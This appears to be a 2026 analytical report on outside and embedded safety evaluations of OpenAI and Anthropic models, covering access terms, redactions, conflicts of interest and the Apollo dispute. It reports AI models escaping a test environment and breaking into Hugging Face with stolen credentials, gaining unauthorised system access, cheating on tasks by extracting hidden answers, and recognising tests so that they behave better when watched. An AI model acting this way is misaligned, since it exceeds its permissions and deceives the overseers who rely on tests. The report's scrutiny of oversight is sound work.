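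| Robustness | Tests the model with the outsider's own methods, including attacks on its safeguards | Flaws that need more time, skill or access than the outsider has |
| Supplementation | Provides specialist knowledge or extra staff for the developer's own assessment | Whether the developer's safety claims are true |

Suppose a developer says its model cannot help much with making a biological weapon. To check this claim, an outside biologist might look at whether the test questions cover the hardest steps or only general microbiology. A reviewer who only reads the method can't catch mistakes made while running the test. Rerunning the test can reveal them, but it takes time and computing power.

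Red teaming falls mainly under robustness, the use most likely to turn up a danger the developer had not considered, because the outsiders decide how to look. Supplementation can greatly improve a developer's own testing, but it adds little independent evidence. A reader who learns only that "outside experts" helped test a model can't tell which of the three jobs they did.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may bring in assessors at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the scope largely up to the developer. It also says that outside assessments complement a developer's own safety work but cannot replace it, and that few organisations were able to do them rigorously.

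### Time and payment

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless".

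*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Eight sources are stronger evidence than one, but they were anonymous, and the reported cuts applied to OpenAI's staff as well as to outside groups. The story therefore doesn't show how much time outside testers lost.

A simple calculation illustrates what such a cut could do. Suppose a tester has the same chance of finding a flaw in every hour of work and needs 200 hours on average. The probability of finding it within h hours is then 1 − e^(−h/200). This probability is 0.18 for one person working a 40-hour week, above 0.99 for one person working full-time for six months, and 0.86 for ten people working for a week without duplicating each other's work.

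A developer can therefore make up for some of the lost time by hiring a larger team. But testers have to design a test, run it, find out what went wrong and run it again, and extra staff can't shorten this sequence much. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that METR, Apollo and the American government institute still lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

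In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to approve a model, but assessors who want repeat business still have a reason to please OpenAI.

OpenAI gives testers deeper access when it thinks the test requires it. For GPT-5, some tested versions with fewer safeguards, which shows what the model could do for a user who got past them. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of this reasoning revealed many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's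 answers to a checklist of METR's questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's word.

### OpenAI's right to approve a report

Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual mistakes. The reports on GPT-5 by METR and the testing firm Irregular went through this review, as did Apollo's report on o1, an earlier OpenAI model.

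OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires a tester to get written approval before publishing anything. It also treats the tester's own work and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information, so without permission the tester could not tell readers what it had agreed to keep secret. Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public.

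That exception helps less with early versions of a model and versions without safeguards, which testers may most need to examine. OpenAI doesn't normally release these versions, so results from them could stay confidential after the finished product is on sale. Under the terms reported by the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators could publish freely about a released model if they tested it independently after release. But they would then have less access, and their findings would come too late to affect the release.

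For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it says that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, opened with the same notice that OpenAI's approval was required.

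OpenAI allowed some unflattering results to be published. According to the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. This is some evidence that r, the chance that a report discloses what the tester found, was well above zero, but not that it was close to 1, because outsiders see only the reports that OpenAI approved. Outsiders might notice if OpenAI blocked a report from METR, which publishes regularly, but probably not if it blocked one from a firm that rarely publishes.

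Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser terms for METR's Frontier Risk Report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they gave METR non-public information without requiring the right to approve the text. METR still removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission. According to the same paper, exit clauses are also a risk because they let a developer withdraw from an assessment and keep adverse findings private. The public might then learn only that a review had taken place.

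### Testing only the finished model

Outsiders have often tested a model shortly before release, after the developer had trained it and when staff might already have been using it for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, including the one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development.

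Apollo gives several reasons why testing the finished model is not enough to catch some dangers. A model with harmful aims could act inside the company long before release, for example by running without authorisation or by corrupting the training of its successor. Testing the model alone also won't reveal gaps in the company's procedures, such as monitoring software that doesn't cover every place where the model is running.

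These dangers are out of scope, so s is zero in the model of a clean report, and such a report does not change the reader's probability of a flaw.

The argument is convincing for incidents during development, which a later test can't prevent. It is less convincing as a reason not to test the finished model. The same harmful tendency might still be present at release, and finding it would protect users and warn the developer about its next model. OpenAI also gave some outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and GPT-5, which are copies saved before training was complete, but these few copies don't show how the company used or monitored the model.

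*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an earlier post from Apollo, proposes a fuller examination in which outsiders study the training tasks, the reward signals, a series of checkpoints and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation, since it wanted to do the work and in November 2026 announced a pilot inside OpenAI. But METR had reached a similar conclusion after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that if later models show less bad behaviour, a test before release can't establish whether they have improved or only learned to avoid detection.

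Developers also keep changing models after release. The British government's institute, UK AISI, suggests testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools, retrains it for a particular field or lets it handle longer texts. A report on the release-day version may be a poor guide to the product customers use six months later.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless to its testers and then act differently with real users.

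In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reports signs that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised it was being tested in 1 to 2 per cent of cases. The figure for later experimental models was 20.6 per cent. Some models searched for the file containing the program that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This result is much better evidence than the rising percentages because it indicates that recognising a test changes what a model does.

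The trend since then is hard to read, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In May 2026, *Scheming research* reported that Muse Spark, a model from Meta, had the highest rate Apollo Research had yet seen. Apollo then found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might recognise tests less often or might only be less open about doing so.

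How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in a hundred of the prompts it doesn't recognise as tests, and never on the others. As before, 520 independent prompts would catch the misbehaviour with probability 0.995 if the model recognised none of them as tests. That probability would fall only to about 0.95 if the model recognised 43 per cent of them, but to about 0.23 if it recognised 95 per cent.

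Occasional recognition of tests is therefore a modest problem that testers can partly solve with more prompts, but near-total recognition is much worse. The problem may be greater than this calculation suggests, because the most dangerous scenarios are often the most artificial and may be the easiest for a model to recognise. Apollo's answer is to give testers access to the model's internals, so that they don't have to rely on what it writes.

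### How tools and judgement change the result

The earlier university network test showed that different software built on the same AI model could find six flaws or none. Results from tests of the model itself also depend on the software used with it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and sent them prompts as an ordinary user would. A model that can run programs, check the results and try again may do things it never would in such a test.

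METR gives tools to the models it tests and measures each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was very difficult to measure because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published the estimates it got by treating the cheating in different ways.

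| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the testers, model and tasks were the same. Each scoring rule can be defended, because a model that breaks the task's rules has not shown that it can do the task properly, but one that finds hidden answers has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

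METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent of OpenAI than a reader would assume from the phrase "evaluated by METR".

Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence contractor that also evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses vary between prompts. Publishing this variation would help readers interpret a result, and so would a measure of the effort an attack takes. Gray Swan says it estimates how much work an attacker needs to make a model break its rules, which is more useful than a pass or fail because every model may eventually fail.

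### What companies do with the findings

A test that finds a real danger reduces the risk only if someone acts on the result. In November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler examined this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about leading AI models.

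Casper and colleagues classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning they came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a serious hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met further criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

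The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). They found some public policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses involved binding action.

A developer may fix a problem quietly, or announce the fix without crediting the tester, so the 86 per cent does not measure how many dangers companies ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true figure is higher or lower.

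The sample also limits what the study can show about commissioned tests. It includes researchers whom no developer had hired, and a company might respond differently to testers it had chosen. The sample contains only published reports, so it omits any finding that a developer kept private. A company that blocked publication of the worst findings and fixed none of them would look better in this study than one that let testers publish everything.

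Outside tests have led to fixes. The study found a specific, documented response to 25 of the significant findings, and Brundage and colleagues reported that the British and American institutes had found problems that developers fixed before release. Such fixes are the clearest benefit of early testing, because users never encounter the flaw.

OpenAI describes a different kind of improvement in its work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. The company retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible so it could estimate what a malicious user might achieve with biology or cyberattacks. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks, a type of review the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation.

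The reviewers pointed out gaps that mattered to the release decision, and OpenAI changed its retraining method. This improved the test rather than the model's safeguards, but a better worst-case estimate matters when a developer can't recall the model after release. OpenAI also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so outsiders could judge its response to each one.

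## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute with Apollo Research

The outside reviewers of gpt-oss examined methods and results that OpenAI had prepared. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems and records, and may find problems the developer did not know about or did not mention. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work this way. By early December, one of the four, Apollo Research, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had read the scope of its assessment far too narrowly.

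### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

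The terms of that investigation set a precedent for the later agreements. METR (2026) writes that it could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They agreed on wording to mark the redactions, and a statement at the top of the report indicates whether METR thought OpenAI had removed anything important.

Anthropic then pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. He promised "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. This is a demanding standard, because an ordinary researcher at the company can question colleagues on other teams, read internal discussions and follow up surprising answers without asking permission each time.

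Apollo spent the following weeks setting out what it wanted from such access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might not amount to much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions about development. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build more capable models:

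1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests and red teaming give no sign that the model tends to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while staff were using it inside the company.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine its alignment and the controls on it, or those of its successors. Testing the finished model mainly helps check the second claim. Checking the others requires training records, logs of internal use and an understanding of how the company monitors its models.

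### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports an allegation that they had given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement included in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI accused them of handling the information outside company procedures.

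Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. The three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

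Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR had been his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

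OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News notes that the company did not describe the violations in detail. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. An outsider would need to see the rule and the messages to judge whether dismissal was proportionate. Balesni is inferring the company's motive, and outsiders can't easily check either his account or OpenAI's denial.

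The dismissals matter to embedded testing even if OpenAI was right, because evaluators learn a lot from what employees volunteer. If ten employees know about a gap in the company's monitoring, and each would independently mention it to an evaluator with probability 0.2, the evaluator has a 0.89 probability of hearing about it from at least one of them. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's probability to 0.05, the evaluator's falls to 0.40. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much the dismissals changed what OpenAI's staff will say. Such fear would lower detection (d), so a contract that lets the evaluator publish everything it learns would not offset the effect.

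### Four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The announcement also set out common protocols on scoping, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

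The table compares the main terms as OpenAI and the testers announced them. A dash marks a term without confirmed details.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developer | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
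| Length | Four months, with six staff | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | — | — | No funding from leading developers, as a general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
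| Who approves staff | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

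OpenAI generally offers its outside assessors compensation, so Apollo and Goodfire may be taking payment. Goodfire's independence is also doubtful because its work, according to OpenAI, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, meaning extra help with the developer's own assessment.

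The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A company that refuses that much money is probably not desperate to please OpenAI, but it is still awkward to publish a critical report about a possible buyer, particularly one that might try again.

METR's task is narrow but well defined. It will examine the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had carried out, in which OpenAI trained a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities, and it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI had also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of the monitors. METR can't establish how OpenAI's other runs went from this one, but it can give a sound answer to the question it took on.

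Apollo Research took on a broader question, and it had worked with OpenAI before. The joint work it lists includes a study which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. That result was made public, although it is unflattering to a developer that relies on this kind of training. But Apollo had also helped to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming, so it was not a complete outsider to the subject.

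Critics objected at once that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the non-profit AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four testers seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo could talk to employees OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached Apollo's staff, the staff had to bring OpenAI in before the conversation became substantive.

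The approved list can limit detection as much as employees' fear can. In the earlier example, if only two of the ten employees who know about the gap are on the list, the evaluator will hear of it with probability 0.36, even though none of the ten is afraid. A company that doesn't know about a gap can't choose the two best people to explain it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, which helps an evaluator who already suspects something and knows whom to ask.

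OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, defended the access, saying it was deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. The company added that embedded evaluation had no established standards and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Companies also have ordinary reasons to limit what outsiders see in a first pilot, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure, but those reasons already existed when Altman made the pledge in September.

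Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

### How an unpaid tester can still depend on the client

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail, and they show how much influence a client can have over a tester it does not pay. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

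Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An evaluator usually learns what access it needs by following up an odd result. If a transcript suggests that a model deceived its users, the evaluator might next want to look at the training data or an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI can stop the inquiry by refusing the request, perhaps for good reasons and without knowing what the evaluator would have found.

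Transluce also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. After the pilot, the two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. A ban on payments can't remove this incentive, but a binding commitment to the second assessment, made before Transluce reports on the first, would weaken it.

Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI sees it before release and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the pilot covers at least one such model. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, receives the full, unredacted findings.

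In the model of a clean report, the disclosure probability r therefore depends on the reader. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an internal-only model, the committee will learn of it but the public will not. This is a safeguard, because people responsible for the company's safety will receive findings that its managers might have preferred to withhold. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee acts on those findings. The restriction also applies to the models outsiders know least about.

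Transluce first raises disputes over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to the company's executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly. These appeals stay within OpenAI's governance, but they let Transluce reach people other than the managers whose work it is reviewing.

### The right to describe the limits

Apollo Research and Transluce both secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

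Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, apply the same idea to redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without seeing the transcripts that would prove it, and would have to take more of the finding on trust.

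Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand another team's work. It also lets the company block an accurate account that Apollo cannot prove another way.

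Readers can learn a lot from a tester's right to mention cuts if testers use it selectively. In the strong test from the earlier table, the client withholds half of all findings, and a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.36. Suppose the tester adds a notice whenever the client withholds a finding. Clients also request harmless cuts, for example to protect trade secrets, and these lead to a notice in a fixed share of the other reports. The table gives the probability of a flaw after a clean report for invented values of that share.

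| Share of other reports with a notice | Clean report without a notice | Clean report with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

When harmless cuts are fairly rare, a notice that material was cut is a strong warning, and a clean report without one is as convincing as if the client couldn't withhold anything. The warning becomes very weak when nearly every report carries a notice, so a company that routinely asks for many small cuts can weaken it without hiding anything important. The tester can restore some of its strength by stating whether the cuts mattered, as METR did in its report on the Hugging Face incident. Transluce can likewise say so if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

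The same right applies to limits on access, which were soon the subject of the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI.

### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

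Chen's reply is consistent with a misunderstanding. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Apollo planned one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and monitoring. If OpenAI meant to begin with training and widen access later, Meinke may have mistaken the first stage for the whole assessment. But Meinke referred to the "full scope" and took part in the talks, so that mistake would be surprising.

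For the first stage, OpenAI had promised selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and examples of behaviour that those systems had flagged. The word "selected" gave OpenAI a good deal of discretion, but it had promised more than one model, so access to one part of one model's training would be less than it had announced even for that stage. Chen's objection would be much easier to assess with a list of what OpenAI had offered by early December and what it planned to add.

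Nightingale sided with Apollo. It said in its memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was less than Altman had pledged, and was insufficient for assessing the claims in Apollo's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Nightingale's founder had criticised the programme from its first week, so the memo is an informed opinion from a group that already held this view. Its conclusion about the four claims follows fairly directly if Meinke's description is right.

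Suppose a reader gives each of the four claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is then about 66 per cent. If Apollo could examine only training, and confirmed the first claim with certainty, that chance would rise to 73 per cent. It might rise somewhat more because the claims are related, as a model that was never rewarded for subversion in training is probably less likely to attempt it. But Apollo could not confirm even the first claim by examining one part of one model's training, because the rewards might have gone wrong in another part.

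METR's assessment also covers a single training run, and METR has not publicly complained of a similar mismatch. How much an assessment covers matters less than whether its scope fits the claim. A report that found no reward for subversion in one part of a run would be useful and honest if it made no broader claim. But customers or lawmakers might read "Apollo assessed OpenAI's models for subversion" and assume that Apollo had examined all four claims.

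Apollo had its own reasons to press for more. It had argued since September that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has, and a broad assessment would support its case for more work of this kind. It had accepted the pilot knowing that the terms were limited, and EconoTimes reports that Apollo had earlier said they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its complaint in December concerned a further narrowing of those terms.

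Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate leading models, and has offered third-party assessors as an alternative. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant enough access for the results to be credible, but also a reason to want to say it has embedded assessors even if they can see little. Asked about the dispute, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety. Her quoted remarks did not address what Apollo could examine.

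The contract did at least let outsiders hear about the problem early. If its terms had been confidential, as they were in one of OpenAI's earlier contracts, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and withdrawing. Readers would then have seen a narrow report, or none, without knowing why. Chen's annoyed reply also shows that speaking up can strain relations with the client, and a smaller tester with fewer public supporters might have kept quiet.

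OpenAI and Apollo were still in talks when Faisal reported the dispute on 5 December. Apollo had promised to list in its reports any questions it could not assess. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, that list should include at least three of the four claims.

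## Anthropic's outside evaluators: METR, SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators shortly before OpenAI did. In September 2026 it hired the first, Accenture, a large consulting firm that was also one of its customers. In October it announced access for the second, METR, which takes no money from AI developers. METR had already publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning about risk, and it did so again within weeks.

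### What METR can see and publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in a September essay that embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this should let them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees.

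Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo could talk only to employees the company had approved.

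Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to cut some sensitive material, so a report may give METR's verdict but omit the evidence for it.

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because the information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Sharing it with an evaluator creates a security risk, because attackers can target the evaluator instead. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

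In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, before METR had reported anything, staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The gap in the first scan might have gone unnoticed if nobody outside the company had asked for the records.

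### Expertise and independence

Anthropic set two criteria for its evaluators, expertise and independence. They must know how to assess advanced models and how such tests go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

The table compares the three organisations that Anthropic named as evaluators. A dash marks a point without confirmed details.

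| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Measuring what AI agents can do and whether developers can control them | Biological risks | Deploying AI in businesses and governments; its AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation |
| Payment from Anthropic | None, but free use of its models | — | Yes |
| Other business with Anthropic | — | — | Largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

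METR meets the expertise criterion most clearly. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. It accepts a significant amount of free model use from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Any evaluator needs access to the model under test, but the free use also supports METR's other work and would be expensive to replace. METR is therefore financially independent of Anthropic in the ordinary sense, but its operations are less clearly independent.

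SecureBio covers a subject outside METR's specialty. Its independence depends largely on how much of its income comes from the developers it evaluates, and on whether it could afford to lose one of them as a client.

### Accenture as customer and evaluator

Accenture's work includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models follow their developer's intentions. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR reported in its August 2026 funding update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's share may not all go to Accenture in fees.

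*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture already had the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer. Accenture's staff therefore rely on a product made by the company under evaluation. If its clients also use Claude, a damaging report could make Accenture's consulting work harder to sell.

These ties would not bias every finding in the same direction. Accenture has good reason to look for flaws that could damage its clients' systems or expose their data, because its clients would blame it too. It has less to gain commercially from finding that Claude could help a stranger make a weapon. The fees may matter little to a company as large as Accenture but a great deal to Faculty.

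Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and acknowledges that this is a problem. It says the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. It also says that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for safety. It presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm knows how businesses use AI.

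Pooled funding would remove the fees but not Accenture's wider relationship with Anthropic. Accenture would still use Claude Code, and it would probably violate the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed ban on other significant business with the developer being evaluated. To judge the conflict of interest, a reader would need to know whether Faculty's evaluators work separately from the people who deploy Claude, and who at Accenture can change a report.

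### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developer did not intend. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that they were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

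METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

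This support is weaker than it sounds. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan in secret is fairly safe whatever its aims, but a more capable successor may not be. The reviewers' judgement therefore applied to the models of July 2026 and offered little reassurance about later ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. They started before the October announcement and did not have employee-like access. The internal version still contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

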